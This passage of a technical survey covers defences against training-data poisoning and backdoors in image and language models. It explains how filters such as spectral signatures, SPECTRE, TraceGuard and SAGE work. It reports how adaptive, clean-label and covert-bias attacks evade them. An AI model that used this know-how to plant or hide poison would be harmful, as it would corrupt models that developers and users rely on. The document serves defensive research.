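A team could also give each source a trust score and prefer sources with high scores. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals developers can use. Both signals favour people who are already well known. An independent researcher with accurate data could score lower than a careless one at a famous university, and a new website has no citations.

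Attackers can also acquire a good reputation. Anyone who buys an expired domain may inherit the trust its previous owner built up. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any choice of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best". A malicious contractor can do honest work for months before poisoning any data. A record of passing audits is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a contractor hides 90 poisoned examples among 10,000, and a reviewer reads 60 of the 10,000 at random. The contractor has a 58% chance of passing, even if the reviewer recognises every poisoned example they read.

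Trust scores do less harm if the team uses them to decide what to check more closely instead of what to exclude. A low score then delays a newcomer and gives the team some extra reviewing, and it shouldn't count for much more than that. In the earlier example of a 100-million-document corpus, about one flagged document in 22,000 was poisoned. If documents from new sources were ten times as likely to be poisoned as the average, about one in 2,200 of their flagged documents would be poisoned, so almost every newcomer whose work the filter flagged would still be innocent.

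## Filtering data without verified examples

Source checks can't reveal a dishonest contractor or a malicious comment on a reputable page, so the defender also has to examine the data itself. Without samples confirmed as clean or poisoned, a filter has to rely on an assumption about how the two differ.

The best-known methods from 2018 to 2021 rely on similar assumptions. The defender trains a model on the suspect data and expects the model's internal representations of poisoned samples to be distinguishable from those of clean ones.

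### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced one of the first of these methods in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. In the attacks they studied, the attacker put a small mark on pictures of planes, for example, and labelled them "bird". Only the mark makes "bird" the right answer for these pictures, so a network that learns to give that answer has to respond strongly to the mark. The method looks for this response:

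1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Take all the samples with one label and record the network's internal representation of each, which is a list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average representation from each one.
4. Find the direction *v* along which the results vary most.
5. Measure how far each sample lies along that direction and square the distance.
6. Remove the samples with the highest scores.
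7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then retrain the network from scratch.

If R(x) is the representation of sample x and R̄ is the average, the score is

score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose 20 images have the label "bird", four of them are poisoned, and the network represents each image with two numbers. The average representation is (4, 3).

| Images | Representation | After subtracting the average | Score |
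|---|---|---|---:|
| 4 clean | (2, 2) | (−2, −1) | 1 |
| 4 clean | (6, 2) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| 4 clean | (4, 1) | (0, −2) | 4 |
| 4 clean | (4, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 poisoned | (4, 7) | (0, 4) | 16 |

In the third column, the squares of the first numbers add up to 32 and the squares of the second numbers add up to 88, so the second number varies more. No diagonal direction has greater variation in this example, so each image's score is the square of its second number.

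The defender still has to decide how many images to remove. Tran and colleagues ask for an upper limit on the number of poisoned samples in a class and remove 1.5 times that many. With a limit of four, the defender removes six images, including all four poisoned ones and two clean ones. With a limit of two, the defender removes three images and leaves one poisoned image in the data. With a limit of eight, the defender removes eight clean images along with the poisoned ones. In this example, the gap between scores of 16 and 4 shows which images to remove, but the scores of real poisoned and clean images often overlap.

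Without the four poisoned images, the first number would vary most, and a defender who assumed there were at most four poisoned images would remove six clean bird images because they were unusual in some natural way.

Natural variation can also hide poison. Suppose the images in the first two rows were at (0, 2) and (8, 2) instead. The first number would then vary more than the second (128 versus 88), so the method would score the images by the first number. All four poisoned images would score 0, the lowest possible score.

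Tran and colleagues give a condition under which this can't happen. Let δ be the distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations, ε the poisoned share of the class, and σ an upper limit on the standard deviation of either group in any direction. If

δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cutoff catches more than 1 − ε of the poison and flags less than ε of the clean samples. When a tenth of the class is poisoned, this requires a distance of about 8 standard deviations. At one in a thousand, it requires about 77. The method can work at shorter distances, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find this way.

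In tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers added 250 or 500 marked images to a class of 5,000. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but filtering and retraining still reduced the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they increased the natural variation by merging cats and dogs into one class. It failed when they applied it to raw pixels, so it seems to need a network that has learned to respond to the mark.

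The filter removes the same number of images from every class because the defender doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 poisoned images, it removes 3,750 of about 50,000 images, and at least 3,500 of those removed are clean.

The method did much worse on poison without a visible mark or a wrong label. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test in which the researchers specified which class was poisoned and had the filter flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most of the attacks, none of the flagged images were poisoned, whereas 135 images chosen at random would have included about 15 poisoned ones. The poisoned images were too close to the clean ones to stand out. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models that work with code.

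### Clusters, neighbours and rescaling

Activation clustering, also from 2018, divides the representations in each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. It works if the poisoned samples form a compact group of their own. Otherwise, the groups may reflect a natural difference, such as whether a bird is flying or perched.

A nearest-neighbour check, often called Deep k-NN, compares each sample's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This suits the attack in which a picture of a dog has the internal representation of a fish. The label "dog" is correct, but the picture's neighbours are mostly fish, so the check flags it. The check would probably miss the cats in hats, because their neighbours are mostly other cats.

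Han and colleagues tested this check on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean-label poisoned images at a time. On average, it caught between 19 and 219 of them, depending on the attack and how much the attacker had altered the images. It also flagged about 187 clean images in every test, or 0.4% of the clean data, so filtering with it removes little clean data even when it catches few poisoned images.

In the test where the filter caught only 19 poisoned images, the attack success rate still fell from 75% to 10%. But the filter may not have caused this drop. The model's ordinary accuracy also fell by about five percentage points, far more than removing 205 of 50,000 images should cause. Something else about the retraining probably differed, and it may have weakened the attack too.

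SPECTRE (2021) improves on spectral signatures by correcting for natural variation. It estimates the average and spread of the clean data using methods that a minority of poisoned samples can't distort much, then rescales the representations so that clean data varies about equally in every direction. In the version of the bird example where natural variation hid the poison, the clean images have a standard deviation of about 2.8 in the first number and 0.7 in the second. After rescaling, the poisoned images are about seven standard deviations from the clean average, and no clean image is more than about 1.4 away in either number. The defender still has to decide how many samples to remove.

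### Poison that doesn't form a cluster

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) cast doubt on SPECTRE, which had looked close to a solution. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, they tested whether a model's representations of poisoned data must be separable from those of clean data. They confirmed that the two were separable in six published attacks, then designed two attacks that made it harder for the model to rely on the trigger alone. As a result, its representations of poisoned images kept more of what the images really showed.

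One study tested four filters on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned images in most attacks. One of the filters, SCAn, looks for separate groups within a class.

| Filter | Poison removed, six published attacks | Poison removed, two new attacks | Clean data removed when there was no poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% and 10% | 15.0% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 0.0% |
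| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% and 0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% and 0% | 1.5% |

The new attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time after SPECTRE filtered the data and the model was retrained. In the bird example, the attacks are like moving the poisoned images from (4, 7) to (4, 3), where there are already four clean images. No calculation using only those two numbers could then separate the poisoned images from those four.

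Activation clustering was erratic even on the published attacks. For three of them, it removed about a third of the poison on average over three runs, which is consistent with removing nearly all of it in one run and none in the other two.

Hiding the poison made one of the new attacks less effective. It succeeded 76.5% of the time before any filtering, compared with 89.0% for the published attack it was based on. Both became easier to detect when the researchers used 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150. Qi and colleagues also used the true labels to draw the best dividing line between clean and poisoned images, and found that some difference remained. A better filter might use that difference, but a defender without labels doesn't know where to draw the line.

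These methods also suit image classifiers better than large language models. The defender has to train a model on the suspect data before cleaning it, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The defender also has to work through the data one label at a time, and most web text has no labels.

### Looking for what poisoned samples share

TraceGuard, the September 2026 filter whose rates were used in the earlier 100-million-document example, avoids both problems. Li and colleagues reason that a small amount of poison can change a model only if many poisoned samples push it in the same direction. Those samples should therefore have something in common, even if each looks normal by itself.

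The filter works on images paired with text. It uses public encoder models to turn each image and text into a list of numbers, then finds each sample's ten nearest neighbours by image and by text. If a sample's image is close to pictures of trucks but its caption is close to captions about boats, the two sets of neighbours disagree. Four of TraceGuard's six features measure disagreements like this. The fifth measures how often a phrase from the sample's text occurs across the corpus, and the sixth measures how much better the text would fit its neighbours without one of its phrases.

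An unpoisoned but unusual picture can score highly on any one feature. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many rank a sample in the top 10%. The count averages 0.5 out of 5 across the corpus.

To decide how much to remove, the filter picks one ranking whose top samples also have high counts and tries several cutoffs, from the top 1% to the top 70%. For each fraction *p*, the contrast *c* is the average count above the cutoff minus the average below it. Among the fractions with a contrast of at least 1, the filter chooses the one with the highest value of

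p(c − 2)

An invented example shows how this works:

| Fraction, p | Average count above the cutoff | Average count below it | Contrast, c | p(c − 2) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 4.5 | 0.42 | 4.08 | 0.042 |
| 5% | 4.0 | 0.32 | 3.68 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 2.33 | 0.033 |

Without verified examples, the filter would start with the top 5% of samples. It then checks whether these samples share phrases that are rare in the rest of the corpus. If they do, it can replace this first selection with every sample that contains one of those phrases. If they share no such phrases, it looks for a small group of samples with feature values far above the rest.

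This revision can matter more than the first selection. In one test, it raised recall from 5.0% to 100% and lowered the false-positive rate from 20.1% to 4.4%.

The defender doesn't have to guess what share of the data is poisoned. But the procedure always selects some samples to remove, even when the corpus is clean. This helps explain why it discarded clean data in the poison-free tests described earlier.

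Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with three other filters on 19 poisoned datasets. CLIPScore removes pairs whose image and text don't match, VDC uses a vision-language model to look for inconsistencies between the image and text, and Detect-CLIP looks for samples with unusual neighbourhoods.

| Filter | Average recall | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| TraceGuard | 98.4% | 5.4% |
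| VDC | 46.9% | 23.0% |
| CLIPScore | 36.5% | 4.6% |
| Detect-CLIP | 7.4% | 3.8% |

CLIPScore's average is misleading because the method caught more than 93% of the poison in six of the attacks and less than 27% in each of the other 13. It checks whether an image matches its text, so it works well when the attacker has paired them carelessly but misses much of the poison when the pairing is plausible.

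### Where TraceGuard fails

TraceGuard's recall never fell below 90% in the main comparison. Its highest false-positive rate was 16.2%, about three times the average. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was 1% or lower in 13 of the 19 cases.

The clearest failure was against an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poisoned samples, but the rest were enough to keep the attack working, and its success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate run, removing all the poison lowered the rate to 1.55%, while removing only the samples that TraceGuard had caught left it at 79%.

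Filtering can also make a model worse even when it removes no clean data. In one of the fine-tuning attacks, removing only the poisoned samples lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 90.2% to 69.5%, apparently because the model had also learned something useful from them.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked. For two of the three attacks they adapted, the changes that reduced detection most also ruined the attack. One version lowered recall to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any filtering fell from 87% to 8%. These two results support the idea that poison needs a shared pattern to work. The third attack is a counterexample, because recall fell from 100% to 12.7% and the attack remained at least as strong as before.

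A corpus may also contain poison from several attackers. The researchers tested TraceGuard on a corpus of 100,000 samples, including 600 poisoned samples from four attacks. It caught at least 90% of the poison from three of the attacks but less than 1% from the fourth, probably because it selects only one set of samples to remove.

That fourth attack, BadCLIP++, is also the one TraceGuard missed completely at every rate tested below 5%. The filter had caught all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main comparison, where it made up only about 0.3% of the corpus, so rarity alone can't explain the misses. The researchers drew new samples for the later test, so the result seems to depend on details of the corpus that a defender would struggle to check.

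The choice of encoder makes an even bigger difference. All the main results use one public encoder. Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests on four others with the same settings. Averaging their results over the 19 attacks gives a recall of 72%, 67%, 63% and 28% for the four encoders. None of the four was best on every attack. On BadCLIP++, for example, one encoder had a recall of 100% and another had 1%, but on a different attack the first had 0% and the second had 99.6%.

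The largest corpus in the study had about 592,000 samples and took three to four hours to process. A collection like LAION-400M is several hundred times larger, and nobody has shown that the filter would perform as well on it.

### Fine-tuning examples that look ordinary

The other September 2026 result is much less encouraging. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* describes an attack that makes a fine-tuned model more likely to reveal questions written by other contributors. In one model, 50 poisoned examples among about 5,000 let an attacker recover 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4%.

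The study tested three anomaly detectors, called CVDD, DATE and SIK, on the mixture of 100 poisoned and 5,040 clean examples described earlier. Each detector examined the questions alone, the answers alone, and both together, for a total of nine configurations. A language model also judged each complete example on criteria such as relevance, safety and privacy. Five of the nine detector configurations caught nothing. The others, along with the language model, did as follows:

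| Filter | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| CVDD, answers only | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| CVDD, questions and answers | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| DATE, questions only | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK, answers only | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Language-model judge | 4.1% | 1.7% |

Poison made up 1.9% of the mixture, so choosing examples at random would give a precision of about 2%. By that standard, only CVDD did better than chance. DATE's recall of 40% looks impressive, but with a precision of 2% it must have flagged about 2,000 examples, or roughly 40% of the data. (The researchers had set the cutoff to flag 2%, so many examples probably had the same score.)

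In CVDD's best result, a flag multiplied the odds that an example was poisoned by about 29, compared with 18 at TraceGuard's average rates. But CVDD still missed about 60 poisoned examples, and 50 were enough for the attack to work.

### Why the two results differ

An anomaly detector flags examples that differ from the rest. The poisoned examples in the crowdsourcing study were fluent, on topic and harmless, so most of the detectors had little to flag. The language-model judge had a similar problem because it assessed the quality and safety of each example individually, and none of the poisoned ones was obviously bad.

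TraceGuard compares samples across the whole corpus and can also compare an image with its text. Most of the attacks in its tests taught the model to connect images with the wrong text, such as a particular object with a false description. A poisoned sample's image neighbours may then not match its text neighbours, even when the pair looks plausible. The crowdsourcing attack taught a general habit without any false statement, and its examples had no images to compare with the text.

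The poisoned examples did, however, use similarly worded requests. A filter that searched for repeated phrases might have found more of them, although ordinary contributors also repeat themselves. The study didn't test such a filter. "Limiting the harm from poison that filters miss" describes how much better a filter can do when the defender knows exactly what to look for.

The researchers' aims also differed. Li and colleagues were developing a filter and tested it mainly on published attacks that competing methods handled badly. The crowdsourcing researchers were developing an attack and tested it against general-purpose anomaly detectors, which weren't designed to find poison. Neither result is a good estimate of how well a filter would perform against an unknown attack.

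In both studies, success depended on how the method was configured. CVDD caught 38.8% of the poison when it examined the answers and none when it examined the questions. TraceGuard's average recall ranged from 28% to 98% depending on the encoder. A defender with no confirmed poison could run every version but would have no direct way to tell which one was working.

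## Using a small set of verified examples

A verified set is a small group of samples that experts have individually confirmed to be clean or poisoned. A filter can use the clean samples as a reference for normal data and the poisoned ones as examples of what to search for. Most published defences that use verified samples use only clean ones.

### Comparing data with a clean set

*SCR*, the image detector described earlier that removed nothing from three clean datasets, needs 30 clean images per class. For each suspect image, it finds the mix of clean images from the same class whose internal representation is closest to the suspect's, then subtracts that mix. Unusual but unpoisoned images also leave a remainder, so the detector looks for a remainder that many images in a class share. It then checks only the classes where this shared remainder is exceptionally large. Without that restriction,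 its average false-positive rate rose from below 2% to between 47% and 63%.

Thirty images per class means 300 verified images for CIFAR-10, but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. *SCR* found that much smaller reference sets weakened detection.

The reference images also have to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens to five defences when some poison gets into the set they treat as clean:

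| Defence and measure | Poison in the "clean" set | Result with a clean set | Result with the poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency detector: poisoned images caught | 1 of 100 | 99.95% | 3.1% |
| MNTD: AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 10 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| I-BAU: attack success rate after repairing a model | 8 of 1,000 | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| Neural Cleanse: attack success rate after repairing a model | 30 of 1,000 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
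| MW-Net: accuracy after training on wrong labels | 20 of 100 | 91.2% | 81.8% |

Zeng and colleagues summarise this as a dramatic loss of performance with less than 1% contamination, but only the I-BAU test used less than 1%. The Neural Cleanse test used 3% and the MW-Net test used 20%, and MW-Net was still more accurate than a model with no defence, which reached 70%.

A later defence is far more fragile. *GARD* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) repairs a backdoored image-text model by retraining it on 20,000 clean images, which lowered one attack's success rate to 0.8%. The rate after repair was 19% when one of the 20,000 images was poisoned, 69% when two were, and 99% when 20 were. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 60% to 61%, so a defender would have seen no sign of the problem. One image had such a large effect partly because the set contained only 20 clean images from the class the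 attacker had chosen.

The chance that a randomly chosen set contains poison depends on how common poison is in the data. If 90 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are poisoned, a random 1,000 will include about nine of them, and even a random 100 has only a 40% chance of including none. A clean set is easy to get when poison is as rare as in the earlier corpus, which had 250 poisoned documents among 100 million. A random 1,000 documents from that corpus would have a 99.75% chance of being entirely clean, even without inspection.

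Where poison is more common, the defender can try to select clean samples automatically, but the result can be worse than choosing at random. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, an existing method chose only poisoned images from the attacked class, where a random choice would have been 90% clean. Their own method, Meta-Sift, divides the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. They expect this to separate clean data from poison because the two follow different patterns. Meta-Sift selected only clean samples under a wide range of attacks.

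### How SAGE works

SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues developed, also uses confirmed poison. It works as follows:

1. Train a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, on a separate dataset. The researchers used CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes. The training rewards the network for giving similar lists to images with the same label.
2. Collect the verified set. For CIFAR-10, this was two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned images.
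3. Measure the cosine similarity between each suspect image and each verified one. This is 1 when their lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Average the labels of the verified images, counting clean as 0 and poisoned as 1, and giving more weight to those most similar to the suspect image.
5. Remove the suspect image if the average is 0.5 or more.

A classifier trained on only 22 images would memorise them. SAGE avoids this by training its extractor on a separate dataset and never training on the verified images. Using a separate dataset also keeps the attacker's poison from influencing the extractor.

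If *gⱼ* is the label of verified image *j* and *sⱼ* is its similarity to the suspect image, the score is

score = Σ gⱼe^(τsⱼ) / Σ e^(τsⱼ)

The number τ sets how strongly the closest images dominate. Here is an invented example with four verified images, two suspect dog pictures and τ = 10:

| Verified image | Label | Similarity to A | Weight for A | Similarity to B | Weight for B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
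| Clean dog | 0 | 0.5 | 148.4 | 0.6 | 403.4 |
| Clean fish | 0 | 0.3 | 20.1 | 0.3 | 20.1 |
| Clean truck | 0 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Poisoned dog | 1 | 0.6 | 403.4 | 0.5 | 148.4 |

The weights add up to 579.3 for each picture. Picture A scores 403.4/579.3 = 0.70, so SAGE removes it. Picture B scores 148.4/579.3 = 0.26, so SAGE keeps it.

Without the clean dog, B would score 148.4/175.9 = 0.84 and SAGE would remove it, simply because the only dog left in the verified set is poisoned. This is why the clean examples need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of evenly across classes, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of 180 to 220. It also needed about five confirmed poisons instead of two to find most of the rest. (In the main tests, SAGE removed between 272 and 506 clean images with a balanced set, so the exact counts are uncertain.)

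The score also depends on τ. Suppose a suspect image is equally similar to all 20 clean images and equally similar to both poisoned ones. To score 0.5, its similarity to the poisoned images must exceed its similarity to the clean ones by ln(10)/τ. The paper gives τ as about 13.0 in one table and 3.5 in another, for what appear to be the same settings. The required gap is 0.18 with the first value and 0.65 with the second, so anyone reproducing SAGE would need to find out which value is right.

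### What two confirmed poisons bought

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on CIFAR-10 against three clean-label attacks that need no trigger, each at three strengths. Each attack used 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and was designed to make the model misclassify one chosen image. They averaged the results over 20 trials per setting, and the table gives the range of those averages.

| Filter | Poisoned images found, of 500 | Total images removed |
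|---|---:|---:|
| SAGE | 480–500 | 769–995 |
| Deep k-NN | 19–219 | 205–406 |
| Meta-Sift, used in reverse | 24–105 | 1,000 |
| EPIC, two attacks on a pretrained model | 374–481 | 9,190–9,290 |
| EPIC, attack on a model trained from scratch | 57–60 | 19,405–20,174 |

SAGE found at least 96% of the poison while removing 1.5% to 2.0% of the data. Between 35% and 51% of the images it removed were clean. EPIC, which drops examples that seem isolated during training, removed up to 40% of the data. In the last row, it found only about 60 poisoned images, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200.

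The comparison gives SAGE an advantage, because none of the other filters used the two confirmed poisons. The researchers also used Meta-Sift, which is designed to select a clean subset, to discard the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. The results are therefore better evidence that two confirmed poisons are useful than that SAGE makes the best use of them.

After filtering with SAGE and retraining, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. This is less impressive for the attack on models trained from scratch, because EPIC also reduced that attack's success rate to between 5% and 10% while leaving about 440 of the 500 poisoned images in the data. Accuracy fell by about five percentage points with SAGE, as it did with the nearest-neighbour check in the same study, so the retraining itself may again have weakened the attack.

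SAGE did worse on Tiny ImageNet, where the researchers tested one attack. It removed 126 of the 250 poisoned images, along with 61 clean ones. The attack succeeded in two of 20 trials, down from six without the defense. Han and colleagues suggest that the attack fails unless enough poisoned images remain. The extractor may have transferred poorly to the new images, and they warn that it could do even worse on images such as medical scans.

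Clean-label backdoors were harder to remove:

| Backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 | Success rate with no defence | Success rate after SAGE |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% |

A backdoor that works 46% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can retry. One competing filter, FLARE, reduced all four success rates to about 10% or less, but the retrained models classified only 46% to 55% of ordinary images correctly. Three older filters that used no confirmed poison reduced Narcissus's success rate more than SAGE did, with some loss of accuracy.

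### Finding the first two

SAGE requires two samples already confirmed as poisoned by the attack it is used to detect. Han and colleagues could supply them because they had made the poison themselves.

A defender searching for poisoned examples might have to check many clean ones. Poison made up 1% of the CIFAR-10 data, so inspectors who made no mistakes would check about 200 random images to find two poisoned ones. The professional annotators in the earlier study caught only about 14% of clean-label poison, so they would need to check about 1,400 images to find two, and would also flag around 130 clean ones. Experts would then have to work out which two of the flagged images were poisoned. In the 100-million-document corpus, even perfect inspectors would need to read about 800,000 documents to find two poisoned ones.

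Inspecting the samples that a filter ranks as most suspicious is much faster. But suspicious samples that annotators pass as clean shouldn't go into the clean set. Suppose 1% of the data is poisoned, and a filter's flag multiplies the odds of poison by 18, as TraceGuard's did on average. A flagged image that the annotators pass then has about a 15% chance of being poisoned, compared with 1% for a random image that they pass. The chance that twenty such flagged images are all clean is only 4%. The defender should therefore choose the clean examples at random within each class, and use the filter only to look for poison.

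Attackers can also exploit how samples are chosen for inspection. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked active learning, in which a model picks the examples it is least certain about and people label them. They designed poisoned images that the model would be uncertain about, and therefore pick, but whose poisoning annotators wouldn't notice. The attack succeeded up to 94% of the time with 0.5% to 1.0% of the data poisoned.

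A past incident can provide confirmed poisoned examples without a search. If a deployed model makes a suspicious mistake, some forensic methods can trace it to the training examples that caused it, although *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that two of these methods do worse when the training data is unbalanced. By then the attack has worked once, but the defender can use the recovered examples to clean the data before retraining.

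*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses about ten recovered inputs containing a trigger to work out what the trigger does to an image, then builds a scanner that checks other models for backdoors of the same type. In tests on five backdoor types, each with 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, these scanners classified 88% to 98% of the models correctly. Neural Cleanse classified 88% correctly on the simple patches it was designed for, but only 45% on one kind of photo filter, where guessing would get about 50%.

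### Planting poison as a test

A defender can also test a model with poison they make themselves. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) proposes a test run in which the developer adds a deliberately easy backdoor to the training data, with a trigger that covers 5% to 10% of each input. The developer increases the share of poisoned examples until the model suddenly starts to learn the backdoor. A real attacker should need more poison than this, because realistic triggers are smaller or more complex and so harder to learn. Including the test when choosing training settings such as the learning rate made models withstand three to five times as much poison, with a small loss of accuracy.

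This measures how well training resists poison, not whether a filter finds it. A defender could test a filter similarly by planting 100 poisoned samples and counting how many it flags. If it flags all 100, its recall on that kind of poison is probably above 97%. The poison in this test should be hard to notice, because a filter that catches a huge trigger may miss a subtle one. The defender also has to keep a list of the planted samples and delete them before the real training run.

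A defender without confirmed examples could plant poison to help choose between filters, which is otherwise guesswork. Planted poison could also replace the two confirmed poisons in SAGE, but only if it resembled the attacker's. Han and colleagues didn't test this.

Some evidence suggests that planted backdoors can reveal unknown ones inside a model. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that when researchers planted known backdoors in a language model that already had a hidden one, the model's internal representations of the known and hidden backdoors clustered together. The researchers used this clustering to remove the hidden backdoor without knowing its trigger. This method repairs a trained model but doesn't identify the poisoned samples in a dataset.

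### When confirmed poison doesn't help

Two confirmed samples are useful only if the rest of the poison resembles them. An attacker who expects a defence like SAGE could make the poisoned samples more varied. Han and colleagues think this would make each sample less effective, but they haven't measured how much. If two attackers have poisoned the same dataset, confirmed samples from one attack may be no help in finding samples from the other.

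Mistakes in the verified set are another untested risk. If two more poisoned images are mislabelled as clean, and a suspect image is equally similar to them and to the two confirmed poisoned images, the two pairs' effects on its score cancel out. The other clean examples then pull the score below 0.5, so SAGE keeps the suspect image.

Even thousands of confirmed samples may not be enough. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested a classifier on text from four versions of an attack, each aimed at a different subject, such as Catholicism or the UK. The classifier had to label each sample as clean or as one of the four versions. After training on about 12,000 samples of each kind, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of its errors only confused one version with another, which wouldn't matter for filtering, but it also recognised clean text poorly, with an F1 of 0.38. A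 stronger classifier might do better, since this one used a model with 4 billion parameters and read at most 128 tokens of each sample.

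## Limiting the harm from poison that filters miss

Filtering can fail even when the defender knows exactly how an attack works. The strongest evidence is *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, since revised). The paper used 52,000 everyday instructions, such as converting a temperature or naming a novel's author, with answers from a model covertly biased towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The answers looked concise but otherwise ordinary.

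They fine-tuned four models on this data and asked each one 50 versions of "Name your favourite...". Models trained on unbiased answers almost never named the target. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named it after five of the 11 defences they tried. The first row is a control that removes samples at random.

| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
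| Remove a random 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Language-model judge that knows the attack and target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Rewrite every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

No defence worked consistently. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely but had no effect on the UK one. Rewriting more than halved three of the four rates here, although the paper calls its reductions marginal. Rewriting did less for the larger GPT-4.1, where the Reagan rate fell only from 80% to 60%.

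The same filters had worked well on other attacks. A judge that knew what to look for caught every sample in a dataset designed to give a model Hitler's persona. The researchers also rebuilt two attacks that hide a code in ordinary-looking answers. For each attack, they mixed 1,035 encoded examples with 1,035 clean ones, and a judge given the codebook removed every encoded example and kept every clean one. But on the Phantom Transfer data, neither the judge nor a filter based on word frequencies flagged more than 6% of the samples. The versions without inside knowledge flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so a flag was almost no evidence that a sample was poisoned.

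These flag rates are more informative than the success rates after filtering, because each main dataset contained only poisoned samples. If a filter removes half of such a dataset, everything left is still poisoned.

The attack also depended on the poisoned share of the data, unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples had about the same effect as one of 4,000 and 6,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken this attack, and someone who contributes a few dozen examples to a large dataset probably couldn't use it. A supplier who provides the whole dataset could. So could one who provides half of it, since a version with a trigger survived both the informed judge and rewriting in a dataset that was half poisoned. (The next section covers audits of the trained models.)

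### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some controls limit what poison can do without detecting it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and has the models vote. A hash of each sample determines which part it joins. Because the hash depends only on that sample, each sample an attacker adds changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

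Suppose 250 models classify a picture. Of these, 170 vote "dog", 60 vote "fish" and 20 vote for other labels. The most damaging thing a poisoned sample can do is turn a vote for "dog" into a vote for "fish", which narrows the gap by two. The gap is 110, so it takes 55 poisoned samples to produce a tie at 115 votes each. If the tie-breaking rule favours "dog", the result tolerates 55 poisoned samples, and otherwise it tolerates 54. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number of added samples that the result tolerates is

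⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering a sample counts as removing one and adding another, and the hash may put the two versions in different parts. The same vote therefore tolerates only 27 altered samples.

This number is called a certificate. It holds against any attacker, including one who knows the data and the training procedure, and the defender can calculate it without a clean dataset. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that it also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without the poison.

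The guarantee costs accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results, where the last column is the largest attack for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified:

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy | Poisoned samples tolerated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
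| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Handwritten digits are easy to learn from 20 or 50 examples, so the MNIST models still mostly agree. On CIFAR-10, adding more models worsened both the certificate and the accuracy, because models that each train on 200 photographs disagree too often to produce a large margin. A guarantee against nine poisoned images would also do little against the clean-label attacks in the SAGE tests, which used 500.

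### Why voting doesn't scale to pretraining

Even a unanimous vote tolerates at most half as many poisoned samples as there are models. Withstanding the 250 documents in the Souly experiments would therefore take at least 500 models that all agree. If 80% of the models voted for the winner and the rest for the runner-up, more than 830 models would be needed.

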